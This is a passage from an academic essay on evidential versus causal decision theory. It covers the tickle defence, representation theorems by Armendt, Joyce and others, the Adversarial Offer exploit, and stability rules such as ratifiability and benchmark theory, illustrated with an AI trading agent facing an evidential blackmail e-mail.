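In Skyrms's model, an agent facing Newcomb's problem grows more confident that it will perform whichever act currently looks better under EDT. While it is undecided, its choice is strong evidence about the million, so it leans towards one-boxing. As it grows more certain, its choice becomes weaker evidence. When one-boxing makes the million only 0.001 more probable, the two acts are equally good and deliberation stops. The agent is almost sure it will take one box, but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". In the e-mail case, an undecided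 agent would also get stuck before it had ruled out paying.

Huttegger replies that an agent has no reason to stop deliberating at a tie if its act is still evidence about the state. In his model, this evidence keeps weakening throughout deliberation. The agent may lean towards taking one box at first, but it ends up certain that it will take both. This rescues the defence in Newcomb's problem. However, Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, extends the model to unstable decisions, where leaning towards one act makes another look better. Khan shows that, under a plausible account of the tickle, the model gives no resolute answer in these cases.

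Even complete screening off doesn't guarantee that EDT and CDT agree. In *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, Sobel (1986) imagines wanting popcorn at a cinema when he is nearly sure the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the cinema flashes a subliminal advertisement only when there is popcorn, and that he will go for some only if the advertisement influences him. Going would therefore be excellent evidence that there is popcorn.

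If he deliberates by EDT, he becomes convinced that he will go, and therefore that there is popcorn. Eventually he would believe there is popcorn whether or not he went. Going is then no longer evidence of popcorn, but under EDT he should still go. Under CDT he should stay in his seat, because he began with good reason to think the popcorn had sold out and has since learned only what he is inclined to do.

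Newcomb's problem and the e-mail case avoid this difficulty because one act is better in every state. A researcher could easily remove that feature, for example by selling the agent something valuable only if there is no scandal.

### Slips between choice and act

Self-knowledge may tell an agent what it will choose, but people sometimes fail to do what they have chosen. Armendt uses this gap against the defence, with an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Two prisoners who reason alike must each decide whether to confess. Jeffrey's version of the dilemma has these sentences for the prisoner who is choosing:

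| | The other confesses | The other stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | 4 years | 0 years |
| Stay silent | 10 years | 1 year |

In the prisoner's dilemma, confessing is better for each prisoner whatever the other does. Each prisoner's choice is at first evidence about the other's, but suppose self-knowledge removes this evidence and both decide to confess. Van Fraassen adds that each might slip and do the opposite of what he decided, and that if one slips, the other probably does too.

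Suppose each prisoner has a 1% chance of slipping and, if one slips, the other slips with probability 0.9. A prisoner who has decided to confess would stay silent only by slipping, so his silence would be evidence that the other had slipped too. His expected sentence is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 years if he stays silent, and about 4 years if he confesses. EDT therefore favours silence, even though he knows his own mind perfectly and cannot influence the other prisoner.

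The same problem can arise in the e-mail case. If the researcher can foresee slips as well as decisions, an accidental payment is evidence that there is no scandal, even for an agent that knows it has decided to refuse.

To rule this out, the defence needs a further condition, which Armendt calls symmetric fallibility:

Pr(A and chose not-A and R and K) = Pr(not-A and chose A and R and K)

In other words, given its beliefs and desires, the agent must think that in each state it is as likely to slip into A as out of it. Eells and Sober argued that a rational agent should regard the direction of its slips as random. If it thought that its act would match the state whatever it decided, there would be little point in deliberating. They added that when slips make the act match the state only some of the time, standards of rational choice are less appropriate to that extent, so EDT's mistakes in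 such cases count little against it.

Armendt answers that agents can violate the condition and still have a great deal of control over what they do. The prisoner above carries out his decision 99% of the time, so a theory of rational choice should apply to him.

Sobel, who discusses the example as an objection to a related rule, doubts that it is plausible. A stroke might stop one prisoner from confessing, but it is hard to see why the other would have one too. But he thinks a counterexample only has to be possible. The example is also easier to imagine with two copies of a computer program, since a bug in the part that carries out decisions would affect both.

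Armendt gives a stranger example against the assumption that a rational agent's choices depend only on its beliefs, desires and deliberation. Suppose an agent believes that space aliens undetectably influence its choice in a random 1% of its decisions. Even in the other 99%, it doesn't know that the choice is entirely its own. It would be absurd to conclude that decision theory never applies to this agent.

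### An AI that can read its own code

Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge would never face a Newcomb problem, but he objected that decision theory should also guide people who can't tell exactly how strong their beliefs and desires are. Huttegger replies that CDT is demanding too, since its users have to weigh all the relevant causal hypotheses, and that it is fair to compare the best versions of the two theories.

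An AI agent might seem ideally suited to use the defence. Fallenstein had long been uncomfortable with the smoking lesion as an argument against EDT, because an AI would know its own utility function and could take it into account before acting. The e-mail example was meant to be more convincing.

Abram Demski tried to apply the defence to it in a comment. Suppose the argument for paying is correct. The agent can follow the argument, so it concludes that it is the type of agent that pays and that the researcher knows this. When it considers refusing, it still believes the researcher expected it to pay, so it sees no greater risk of a scandal. Refusing is therefore better, which contradicts the assumption.

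Demski found this implausible. When an agent considers refusing, it may well imagine a world where the argument for paying fails, and where the researcher foresaw this and wrote because of a scandal. Refusing is then bad news again. The outcome depends on how the agent evaluates an act it has already concluded it will not perform.

He then considered a more precise design, in which the agent has a description of its own source code and follows a "chicken rule": if it can prove that it will perform some act, it does something else. Otherwise, it chooses by EDT. The rule keeps the agent uncertain of its own act, so it doesn't have to evaluate an act with probability zero. But the rule also blocks the defence, because the agent can't work out in advance that it will pay when the rule might make it refuse. It knows that the researcher has predicted it correctly, so paying is still evidence that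 there is no scandal, and it pays.

Without the chicken rule, an agent could be fairly confident of its choice, but this would not be enough against a sufficiently good predictor. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it will refuse, and the researcher makes one mistake in a million predictions. If the agent did pay, the researcher would be much more likely to have foreseen this than to have made a mistake. Huttegger accepts that the defence can fail when an agent believes that the predictor knows more than the agent does about how the agent decides.

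He describes such an agent as lacking "integrity", because it thinks that something besides its beliefs, desires and decision rule influences its choice. A program can be at the same disadvantage without any hidden influence. The researcher can run a copy of the program to the end and see what it does. Even with access to its own code, the program can't always do this before deciding, because a complete copy would have to run another copy first, and so on.

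### An agent that might be a simulation

Another reply, from Treutlein (2017) in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, is that if someone simulates us to predict our actions, we can't be sure that we are not in the simulation. If the simulated agent could tell, its response would no longer be a good guide to what the real agent will do.

Suppose the researcher simulates the agent reading the e-mail whether or not there is a scandal, and the simulated agent cares about the real agent's money. Reading the e-mail then rules out much less, because a simulated agent would read it in either case. On one way of assigning probabilities, the chance of a scandal stays at 0.4% whatever the agent does, so paying and refusing have the same expected costs as before the e-mail arrived.

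Another method gives more weight to possibilities in which more copies of the agent read the e-mail. The chance of a scandal is then about 0.2% if the agent pays and 0.8% if it refuses, and the expected costs are $100.1 million for paying and $1.2 million for refusing. An EDT agent refuses under either method.

Under this reply, the agent still has a reason to take one box. If a simulated agent's choice determines whether the million goes into the box, an agent that might be simulated has both a causal and an evidential reason to take one box. The reply therefore gives both verdicts that the one-box version requires. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* uses similar reasoning for a version in which the agent can see inside both boxes.

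But the reply works only against some predictors. A researcher who analysed the code without running it, or who studied how similar agents behave, would not create a simulated reader. A simulated agent might also care only about what happens to itself. Uncertainty about one's place in the world does not make EDT safe in general, since Conitzer's Dutch book depends on that uncertainty.

### Paying not to know

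Demski thought blocking the researcher's e-mails in advance was less pathological than paying, but still an odd way to manage the news. Whether blocking them is a remedy depends on what the agent gains by not knowing.

In Optional Newcomb, for comparison, an EDT agent pays $1 not to see into the opaque box, because it would take both boxes if it saw the contents. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the agent expects $989,999 if it pays and about $11,000 if it does not.

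Isaacs and Levinstein think this may be a problem for EDT, but a less serious one than Torture. The agent would rather commit to taking one box, and it pays to remain ignorant only because it can't make that commitment.

Blocking the e-mails protects the agent from a later choice, as the $1 payment does in Optional Newcomb, but it also prevents the loss of $100 million. A CDT adviser who knew how the EDT agent would respond to the e-mail would therefore recommend a spam filter. A CDT agent would refuse to make the $1 payment, because it does not put any money in the box.

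The filter is therefore a real but limited remedy. It doesn't help an agent that first hears of the scheme from the e-mail. It also has to conceal that a message has arrived, because an agent that found out could still decide to retrieve it and pay. An agent that refused to pay would not need a filter.

Whether any of this deserves Lewis's comparison with an ostrich depends on what the comparison means. In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Ahmed accepts that EDT recommends some acts that signal good news without causing it, and others that scramble their own signals of bad news, and he finds both defensible. Isaacs and Levinstein report that he distinguishes several senses of "ostrich-like", some of which apply to every standard decision theory and some of which do not apply even to EDT. He would reserve the term for theories that recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example by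 taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic.

EDT does not recommend the pill, since taking it is not evidence that anything is fantastic. Paying the researcher isn't ostrich-like in this sense either, because the agent has good evidence for its belief that there is no scandal. Without disputing the definition, Isaacs and Levinstein object to paying for good news about something the payment does not change, which an agent with perfectly accurate beliefs can still do.

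## Axioms for causal decision theory

Causal decision theory is based on the objection that Isaacs and Levinstein raise. Its proponents think an act's value should depend on what the act causes, so news about things the act doesn't affect should add nothing to that value. EDT gives the right answer in most decisions, but Lewis thought that "even then the full story is causal".

Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, describes EDT's mistake as a failure to use information. The trading agent believes that payment is correlated with the absence of a scandal, but also that payment has no influence on scandals, and EDT's formula uses only the first belief. *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* makes a milder complaint. It accepts acting for the sake of good news, but objects that EDT fails to separate good news about what nature has provided from good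 news about what the act will achieve.

### Dependency hypotheses

CDT leaves out the wrong kind of news by using dependency hypotheses, which fix in advance everything the act cannot influence. In the e-mail case, the agent needs two:

- There is no scandal, whatever I do. I would lose $100 million by paying and nothing by refusing.
- There is a scandal, whatever I do. I would lose $250 million by paying and $150 million by refusing.

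CDT's formula then shortens to

U(A) = Σ_K P(K) × V(A and K)

where V(A and K) is the value of doing A if K is true. If the agent gives the scandal a probability of s after reading the e-mail, paying is worth −100 − 150s and refusing is worth −150s. Refusing is better by $100 million for every s, just as taking both boxes is better by $1,000 however likely the million is.

The agent doesn't have to be sure how the world works, since it can include rival causal stories among its hypotheses, as Armendt recommends. Suppose the agent suspects that the researcher can make a scandal disappear and would do so if paid. It adds a third hypothesis, under which paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million. Paying is better by $50 million under this hypothesis and worse by $100 million under the other two, so a CDT agent pays to make the scandal disappear if it gives the third hypothesis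 a probability above two thirds.

Lewis and Brian Skyrms describe the hypotheses differently. For Skyrms, each one specifies all the factors outside the agent's influence that matter causally to the outcome. Lewis uses conditionals about what would happen if the agent performed each act. The simplest version, from Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard and William Harper, requires a definite outcome for every act. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* shows how this version fails when an act has no definite outcome. Suppose you can pay $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. If it is neither true that you would win nor true that you would lose, both conditionals have probability zero, and the theory values the bet at nothing instead of a loss of at least $99. Lewis avoids this by having the conditionals state only what the chances would be. Gallow proves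 that Lewis's and Skyrms's theories agree under fairly mild assumptions.

### Preferences under a hypothesis

Critics complained that CDT had a formula but no representation theorem, while EDT had Bolker's. Armendt supplied a theorem for Skyrms's version by adapting one that Peter Fishburn published in 1973.

In Armendt's system, the agent ranks propositions, as in Jeffrey's, but it also ranks lotteries between them with given odds and has preferences under hypotheses. These conditional preferences differ from preferences for two things being true together. For example, you may be very keen on having medical insurance, supposing you are in hospital, but much less keen on being in hospital, supposing you have insurance.

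Several of the eleven axioms are the usual ones for lotteries. Together, these imply that a lottery's value under any given hypothesis is the average value of its prizes. The most important of the other axioms is a principle of averaging over hypotheses. For example, if you like swimming on a sunny holiday at least as much as swimming on a cloudy one, then swimming on a holiday that may be either must rank no higher than the first and no lower than the second.

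Averaging alone does not stop the agent from paying the researcher, just as it did not in Jeffrey's theory. The exclusion comes from combining it with lotteries. Suppose someone offers the agent a free insurance policy that pays $300 million if there is a scandal, on condition that it refuses the researcher. A fair coin will decide whether the agent pays the researcher or refuses and gets the policy. In millions of dollars:

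| | Supposing no scandal | Supposing a scandal |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −100 | −250 |
| Refuse, with the policy | 0 | 150 |
| Coin toss between them | −50 | −50 |

The coin toss is worth −50 whether or not there is a scandal, so averaging requires it to be worth −50 overall. But an EDT agent that gives "no scandal" a probability of 0.99 if it pays and 0.01 if it refuses will value paying at −101.5 and refusing with the policy at 148.5. It will therefore value the coin toss at the average of these, 23.5, even though it expects to lose $50 million in either case.

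The conflict disappears only if the agent gives "no scandal" the same probability for both options. One axiom guarantees that a suitable comparison always exists, by requiring that for any two incompatible hypotheses, the agent likes something better under the first and something else better under the second. (The insurance policy is better under "scandal".) The theorem therefore gives each hypothesis H a single weight, whatever option x the agent is considering:

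U(x) = Σ_H P(H) × U(x, H)

Here U(x, H) is the value of x under the hypothesis H. If the agent would rather refuse both supposing there is a scandal and supposing there isn't, it must refuse. For the same reason it must take both boxes, so the axioms are an answer to the two-box version of Dewey's question.

An evidentialist will reject averaging over hypotheses in these cases, because paying is evidence about which hypothesis is true. This restates the old dispute about dominance as a dispute about one axiom.

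### Finding the right hypotheses

Savage's axioms let the agent use "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" as its states. Armendt's system includes a test that can rule out such states. Its main condition is that the agent must find an act A equally attractive under the hypothesis K and under the hypothesis "K, and I do A". Once the agent has supposed everything relevant that it cannot influence, also supposing that it does A should not change how attractive A is.

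"There is no scandal" passes because paying is worth −100 under this hypothesis, whether or not we add "and I pay". "The researcher is right" fails because adding "and I pay" changes the value of paying. This hypothesis covers one case where the agent pays and there is no scandal, and another where the agent refuses and there is one. If the two are equally likely, paying is worth −175 under the hypothesis, the average of −100 in the first case and the −250 it would be worth in the second. Adding "and I pay" leaves only the first case, so the value rises to −100.

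When a set of hypotheses passes the test, and the agent describes the consequences in enough detail, Armendt can derive Skyrms's formula from the theorem. A set that fails the test might still give the right value by luck. Similarly, EDT's formula gives an act A its correct value if supposing that you do A leaves your preference for A unchanged and you have described the consequences fully. In Newcomb's problem the preference changes, because supposing that you take both boxes makes the opaque box probably empty and so makes taking both less attractive.

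The axioms don't mention causes. They determine the agent's probabilities uniquely, and its utilities up to a choice of zero and unit, whereas Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms usually allow many different probability functions.

The axioms require a very demanding set of preferences. The agent has to rank lotteries with arbitrarily fine odds and compare options under different hypotheses. It must also evaluate paying on the supposition that it does not pay. Armendt treats these preferences as dispositions that the agent would reveal if it faced the relevant choices. He suggests reading the stronger axioms as conditions on a larger ranking that a rational person's preferences should fit into.

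### One theorem for both theories

Joyce (1999) still considered the lack of an adequate representation theorem to be CDT's main foundational weakness. In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, he set out to remove this apparent advantage of EDT with a theorem that could serve both theories. Its basic notions are probability and preference, each under a supposition.

We can suppose that the agent pays in two ways. We can treat the payment as something we have learned and ask what is true if the agent *does* pay, or we can change only what the payment would change and ask what would be true if the agent *were* to pay. Joyce prefers the second way for decisions, since he thinks that to evaluate an act is "to ask what would happen were it to be done".

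Suppose the agent has read the e-mail and gives probability 0.495 to paying with no scandal, 0.005 to paying with a scandal, 0.005 to refusing with no scandal and 0.495 to refusing with a scandal. To suppose that it does pay, we discard the two cases where it refuses and rescale the probabilities of the other two to sum to 1. To suppose that it were to pay, we use imaging, which moves the probability of each case where it refuses to the nearest case where it pays. Paying does not affect whether there is a scandal, so the nearest case has a scandal exactly when the original does.

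| | Probability of no scandal | Expected result ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Supposing it does pay | 0.99 | −101.5 |
| Supposing it does refuse | 0.01 | −148.5 |
| Supposing it were to pay | 0.5 | −175 |
| Supposing it were to refuse | 0.5 | −75 |

The first method favours paying and the second favours refusing. The same arithmetic separates one-boxers from two-boxers.

Joyce's theorem extends his repaired version of Bolker's theorem. Averaging and the strengthened form of Impartiality remain the main axioms, but they now apply under each supposition. Comparing acts means comparing values under different suppositions, so a two-boxer can satisfy both axioms and still choose by CDT, despite the argument that two-boxers violate Impartiality. The agent's separate ranking of confidence again makes the probabilities unique.

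The generality that makes the theorem attractive also stops it from answering Dewey. An EDT agent satisfies the axioms by supposing in the first way, so they do not exclude news management. To exclude it, we have to add a condition on supposition:

P(K, supposing A) = P(K) for every K that A does not influence

A causal decision theorist wants this axiom, but it contains the word "influence". *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (Bradley 2006) reaches a comparably general result in a different way. Its agent ranks conditional prospects as well as factual ones, and Savage's and Jeffrey's theories are special cases of the theory.

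### Reading "do" off preferences

More recent theorems are meant to recover an agent's causal beliefs from its preferences between interventions. Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021), in *Language-based Decisions*, start with actions of the form do(φ), which make the sentence φ true. Agents can also combine actions using "if … then … else". For example, a government might raise the minimum wage to $15 if the economy is healthy and otherwise do nothing.

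The action do(φ) makes φ true but does not specify what else changes. For example, two politicians can agree that the new wage will be $15 and disagree about whether businesses will close. Bjorndahl and Halpern show that an agent whose preferences are complete and satisfy four axioms acts as if it maximises expected utility and as if do(φ) takes each state to the closest state where φ is true.

1. *Cancellation.* Take two lists of actions, of the same length, that prescribe the same basic interventions equally often in every state. If each action on the first list except the last is at least as good as its counterpart on the second, the last action on the second list must be at least as good as the last on the first.
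2. *Centering.* Doing something only when it is already true is as good as doing nothing.
3. *Specificity.* In any fully described state, the agent must treat a vague action as equivalent to one of its more precise versions.
4. *Transitivity of closeness.* If one state is at least as close as a second, and the second at least as close as a third, then the first is at least as close as the third.

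Cancellation is the axiom that restricts news management. Suppose the first list of acts is "refuse" and "pay", and the second is "pay only if there is a scandal" and "pay only if there is no scandal". Each list contains one payment and one refusal whether or not there is a scandal. By Cancellation, if the agent finds refusing at least as good as paying only if there is a scandal, it must find paying only if there is no scandal at least as good as paying regardless. If it also prefers refusing to paying only if there is no scandal, it must prefer refusing to paying regardless. The argument for taking both boxes has the same form, with the million in place of the scandal and taking one box in place of paying.

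An agent can still pay if it likes one of the conditional payments. For example, someone who thinks the money would make a scandal vanish will happily agree to pay only if there is a scandal. The theorem represents this belief through closeness. In a state with a scandal, we compare "pay" with "pay, and the scandal remains" and "pay, and there is no scandal". An agent that treats "pay" as equivalent to the first believes it can't influence the scandal, while one that treats it as equivalent to the second believes paying would remove it. The axioms allow both beliefs, so they require refusal only if we add the condition that paying doesn't change whether there is a scandal.

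The comparison again requires the agent to rank actions that it cannot perform, because nobody can choose "pay, and there is no scandal" when there is a scandal. The theorem guarantees only that a representation exists. In their proof, Bjorndahl and Halpern choose the probabilities almost arbitrarily and adjust the utilities to fit, so we cannot use the theorem to find out how likely the agent thinks a scandal is.

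Halpern and Piermont, in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, replace closeness with the structural equations now common in social science. Their agent is a central bank that knows how interest rates affect inflation and employment but is unsure about growth. Their five axioms are Cancellation, a version of Centering, a ban on causal cycles, and two conditions that give the agent one definite causal model. If the agent sees no benefit in setting Z to z as well as Y to y, they infer that it thinks setting Y to y makes Z equal z. The causal model is unique in every situation the agent considers possible if and only if exactly one value of Z passes this test each time. It isn't unique, for instance, when the agent doesn't care which of two values a variable takes.

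Halpern and Piermont allow interventions only on variables determined within the model. Variables determined outside it have fixed probabilities that no action can change. If the scandal is treated as an outside variable, the agent must refuse to pay. But treating it that way is already a causal judgement, which Halpern and Piermont leave to whoever builds the model.

Other theorems differ in how much they assume. Schenone (2018), in *Causality*, gives Savage-style axioms equivalent to the existence of a unique graph with arrows from causes to effects. At the other extreme, *Choosing with unknown causal information* (2019) includes a causal version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for an agent that already knows the causal model. It is neutral between CDT and EDT.

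### Does the causal judgement come first?

Ellery Eells objected that an agent can't use Skyrms's formula until it knows which factors are outside its influence and which of them matter to the outcome. He thought a useful decision theory shouldn't require such a subtle judgement. Jeffrey also preferred to do without causes, because the theory would be simpler. If they are right, axioms for CDT only encode causal judgements that the agent has made by other means.

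Armendt's test is meant to answer this objection. His dissertation, *Rational Decision Theory* (1983), had already argued that we can identify suitable hypotheses by how they behave in the agent's preferences, so decision theory doesn't need a theory of causation. He adds that choosing the hypotheses is an empirical matter, and that a choice is correct if it fits the agent's own beliefs about its problem.

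This answers Eells, but the test can reveal only what the agent treats as fixed. An agent could treat the researcher's accuracy as fixed and the scandal as varying with its payment. As under Savage's axioms, it pays if it thinks the researcher is accurate enough. It can satisfy all eleven of Armendt's axioms, and "the researcher is right" now passes his test while "there is no scandal" fails. The agent would rather pay even supposing that there is a scandal and that the researcher has correctly predicted a refusal.

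A causal decision theorist can reply that this agent is wrong about causes, and that axioms of rational preference shouldn't have to correct it. Savage's axioms don't determine how likely rain is, and nobody considers that a defect. EDT also starts from beliefs that its axioms don't supply, about how strongly each act is evidence for each state. Dewey's agent, moreover, has no strange beliefs about causes. It accepts that paying cannot remove a scandal, and it would refuse to pay if it knew whether there was one, yet it pays. Armendt's axioms do forbid that combination.

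I think this reply succeeds, but it depends heavily on using the right kind of supposition. In ordinary English the agent could say, "If I were to pay, the researcher would have foreseen it, so there would be no scandal." Philosophers call this a backtracking conditional, because the agent reasons from the act back to its past causes. CDT has to exclude such conditionals, and Armendt says explicitly that the appropriate ones do not backtrack. Skyrms distrusted unanalysed conditionals because they are ambiguous, so he defined his in terms of objective chances and the factors beyond the agent's influence. His definition removes the ambiguity but uses the idea of influence again.

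The theorems also cannot persuade someone who thinks one-boxing is right, since that person will reject the axiom that forbids it. Sjölander complains that both sides tend to give verdicts on Newcomb's problem without saying what it means for a theory to perform well, and he proposes judging a theory by the results of imposing it on a whole population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two recent arguments for CDT that rely on more general standards. Bacon showed in 2022 that only CDT maximises the expectation of an act's actual value, and Nielsen showed in 2024 that only CDT respects the value of information. The EDT agent in Optional Newcomb violates Nielsen's standard by paying a dollar not to see what is in the box. One-boxers can answer that paying the dollar gets them a million, so they have a reason to reject that standard too.

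## Exploits that causal axioms allow, and rules that demand stable choices

The axioms for CDT protect the trading agent by requiring it to assign the scandal the same probability whether or not it pays. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a predictor who profits from agents that ignore, in this same way, what their own choices reveal.

### The Adversarial Offer

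A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both think the prediction is right with probability 0.75.

If he buys a box, it has a 25% chance of containing $3, so on average he gets 75 cents for his dollar. An EDT agent therefore buys nothing. A CDT agent values each box by how likely it was to contain money before he took his own choice into account. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 and no purchase. A box contains money unless she predicted that he would buy it, so

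P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 1/2 or more. The corresponding box is worth at least $1.50 to him and costs $1, so CDT requires him to buy a box whatever he believes about the prediction. Once he has bought it, he agrees with the seller that it is worth only 75 cents.

The seller only needs to predict better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still values at least one of them at $1.05 or more, while she expects to pay out about 95 cents. People are easier to predict than they think. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

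The buyer breaks none of Savage's axioms, because he maximises expected utility with fixed probabilities. At least one of the two boxes is always full, so at these prices anybody with a single fixed set of probabilities must find at least one worth buying.

### A certain loss

A merely expected loss might not trouble a causal decision theorist, because the two theories disagree about how to calculate expectations. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer she will cancel the offer if he pays her 20 cents.

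He could turn down both offers and lose nothing. But he knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday if he gets the chance. On Monday, CDT treats that purchase like any other future event, so he accounts for its correlation with the prediction, expects to lose 25 cents, and pays the 20 cents. An agent that used EDT on Monday and knew it would use CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so the problem comes from Tuesday's choice.

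One reply is that agents often have good reason to see a choice differently at different times. Before the predictor examines it, a CDT agent would buy a potion that stops it from taking both boxes. Afterwards it has no use for the potion, because it can no longer influence what is in the box. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that nothing similar happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday.

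The buyer could also toss a coin to decide which box to buy. If the seller can't predict the coin, the buyer profits on average. But CDT never requires him to toss it, and permits it at most when the boxes seem equally good. The seller can also watch the buyer and empty both boxes if he takes out a coin. Tossing it would then lose money, so a CDT agent goes back to picking a box directly.

Schwarz developed a more interesting defence for a similar case, Arif Ahmed's Psycho Insurance. Pressing a button costs the agent $1 if a predictor foresaw the press and earns $1 if not. The agent may then bet that the prediction was right, winning 50 cents if it was and losing $1.50 if it was not. An agent that presses and bets always loses 50 cents. Ahmed argued that CDT recommends doing both to anyone who thinks the predictor probably foresaw a press.

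Schwarz replies that the agent should not keep that belief fixed while it deliberates. If it becomes convinced that it won't press, it also becomes convinced that the predictor foresaw this, and it expects to win 50 cents from the bet. Not pressing then still looks best, so the agent can settle on not pressing. It could also settle on pressing, but Schwarz thinks it should choose the best of the states it can settle in. A CDT agent that does so avoids the sure loss.

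The buyer has no such state to settle in. If he becomes confident that he will buy nothing, he also becomes confident that both boxes are full.

### Advice that changes as the agent takes it

Suppose the seller's mistakes are split equally between the two wrong predictions. The table shows each act's dollar value under CDT once the buyer is sure what he will do.

| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
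| Sure to buy box 1 | −0.25 | 1.625 | 0 |
| Sure to buy box 2 | 1.625 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Sure to buy neither | 1.625 | 1.625 | 0 |

In every row, some other act looks better than the one he is sure he will choose. Philosophers call this instability, and their standard example is Death in Damascus. Death has predicted which city you will be in tomorrow, Damascus or Aleppo, and is waiting there. The surer you are that you will be in one city, the better it seems to go to the other.

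Some causal decision theorists think an agent should keep deliberating until its inclinations stop giving it new information. The process works like Skyrms's model for EDT agents, but with CDT's values. In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) applies it to Death in Damascus, where the agent ends up giving each city a probability of 1/2 and valuing them equally. This seems reasonable when the two cities are equally bad.

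In the Adversarial Offer, more deliberation removes the buyer's instability but doesn't prevent the exploit. He ends up evenly divided between the boxes and certain that he will buy one, and he expects a profit of about 69 cents from either. If the seller can foresee how he will break the tie, the buyer still loses 25 cents on average, and on Monday he still pays to avoid this loss.

Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, objects to unstable advice for a different reason: a permission that disappears as soon as you use it isn't a real permission. Several philosophers have proposed rules that would make choices more stable, and these are the verdicts of three of them:

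| Rule | Newcomb's problem | XOR blackmail | Adversarial Offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratifiability | both boxes | refuses | no acceptable act |
| Benchmark theory | both boxes | refuses | buys a box |
| Gallow's theory | both boxes | refuses | buys a box |

### Ratifiable acts

In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), Richard Jeffrey proposed that an agent should choose a ratifiable act, one that still looks best on the supposition that the agent has decided on it. Skyrms makes this precise. Let U(B | A) be the value of B under CDT, using the probabilities the agent would have if it learned that it was going to do A. Then

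A is ratifiable if and only if U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every available act B.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that supposes it will take one box still sees that taking both would earn $1,000 more, so only taking both is ratifiable. Similarly, an agent that supposes it will pay the researcher sees that refusing would save $100 million. Skyrms also proves that if an act stays ratifiable until the moment of choice, and the agent's beliefs change continuously, that act has the highest value under CDT when the agent performs it.

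No act is ratifiable in the Adversarial Offer. Skyrms's Mean Demon is a simpler example. You choose between two acts, and you lose 50 if you choose the first and the demon predicted it, 100 if you choose the second and the demon predicted it, and nothing otherwise. Each act looks worse than the other once you suppose that you will perform it. Skyrms thinks an agent who recognises such a problem may as well ignore ratifiability and choose whatever currently looks best, even though it will regret the choice. A buyer who does this in the Adversarial Offer buys a box.

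If the buyer may toss a coin that the seller can't predict, then tossing it is ratifiable. But the seller could leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts a coin toss. A buyer who knows he will toss the coin would then rather keep his dollar, so again no option is ratifiable.

Even when a ratifiable act exists, it can be a poor choice. *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide* retells an example of Skyrms's with three shells and a perfect predictor. The first shell always hides $1. If the predictor foresaw that you would choose it, the other two hide nothing. If the predictor foresaw that you would choose one of the others, that shell hides $9 and the remaining one hides $10. Only the first shell is ratifiable, because anyone who chooses another could have had a dollar more. Yet people who follow a rule of choosing only ratifiable acts leave with $1, which is $8 less than people get by choosing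 either of the other shells.

Jeffrey hoped that ratifiability would correct EDT's verdicts without bringing causes into his theory. Skyrms points out that defining ratifiability requires identifying states that the agent does not influence, and that once we have those, we can use CDT's formula directly.

### Benchmark theory

Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, from his paper *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem* (2013), uses EDT's probabilities but measures results differently. For each state K it sets a benchmark b(K), and it values an act by how far it can expect to beat the benchmark:

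W(A) = Σ_K Pr(K | A) × [V(A and K) − b(K)]

The benchmark is higher in good states, so an act gets no credit just for being evidence of a good state. A simple choice for b(K) is the average result of the acts available in state K. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is then $500 above the benchmark whether or not the million is there, and taking one box is $500 below it. Refusing the researcher is $50 million above the benchmark, and paying is $50 million below it.

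Under the theory, buying a box in the Adversarial Offer is worth about −$0.71 and buying neither is worth about −$1.08, so the buyer buys a box. Declining is worth less because a buyer who declines has probably passed up two full boxes, which the theory counts against that choice.

The theory has a further weakness, which is that adding an unattractive option can change the benchmark enough to reverse a choice. Suppose the researcher's e-mail also offers the trading agent a terrible hedge, and the researcher treats accepting it as a refusal to pay. In millions of dollars:

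| | No scandal | Scandal |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −100 | −250 |
| Refuse | 0 | −150 |
| Take the hedge | −350 | −149 |
| Benchmark | −150 | −183 |

If "no scandal" has a probability of 0.99 when the agent pays and 0.01 when it does not, the values are:

Pay: 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × (−67) = 48.8

Refuse: 0.01 × 150 + 0.99 × 33 = 34.2

Take the hedge: 0.01 × (−200) + 0.99 × 34 = 31.7

The agent now pays, although refusing is still better by $100 million in both states. We could prevent this by excluding every dominated act before calculating anything, but then the dominance principle would protect the agent without any help from the benchmark.

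### Gallow's stable causal theory

*The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* avoids a benchmark by comparing acts in pairs. For each act, it asks how much better that act would do than the other, given the news that the agent has chosen it. The difference between the two answers is

N(A, B) = [U(A | A) − U(B | A)] − [U(B | B) − U(A | B)]

If N(A, B) is positive, the agent has a reason to prefer A.

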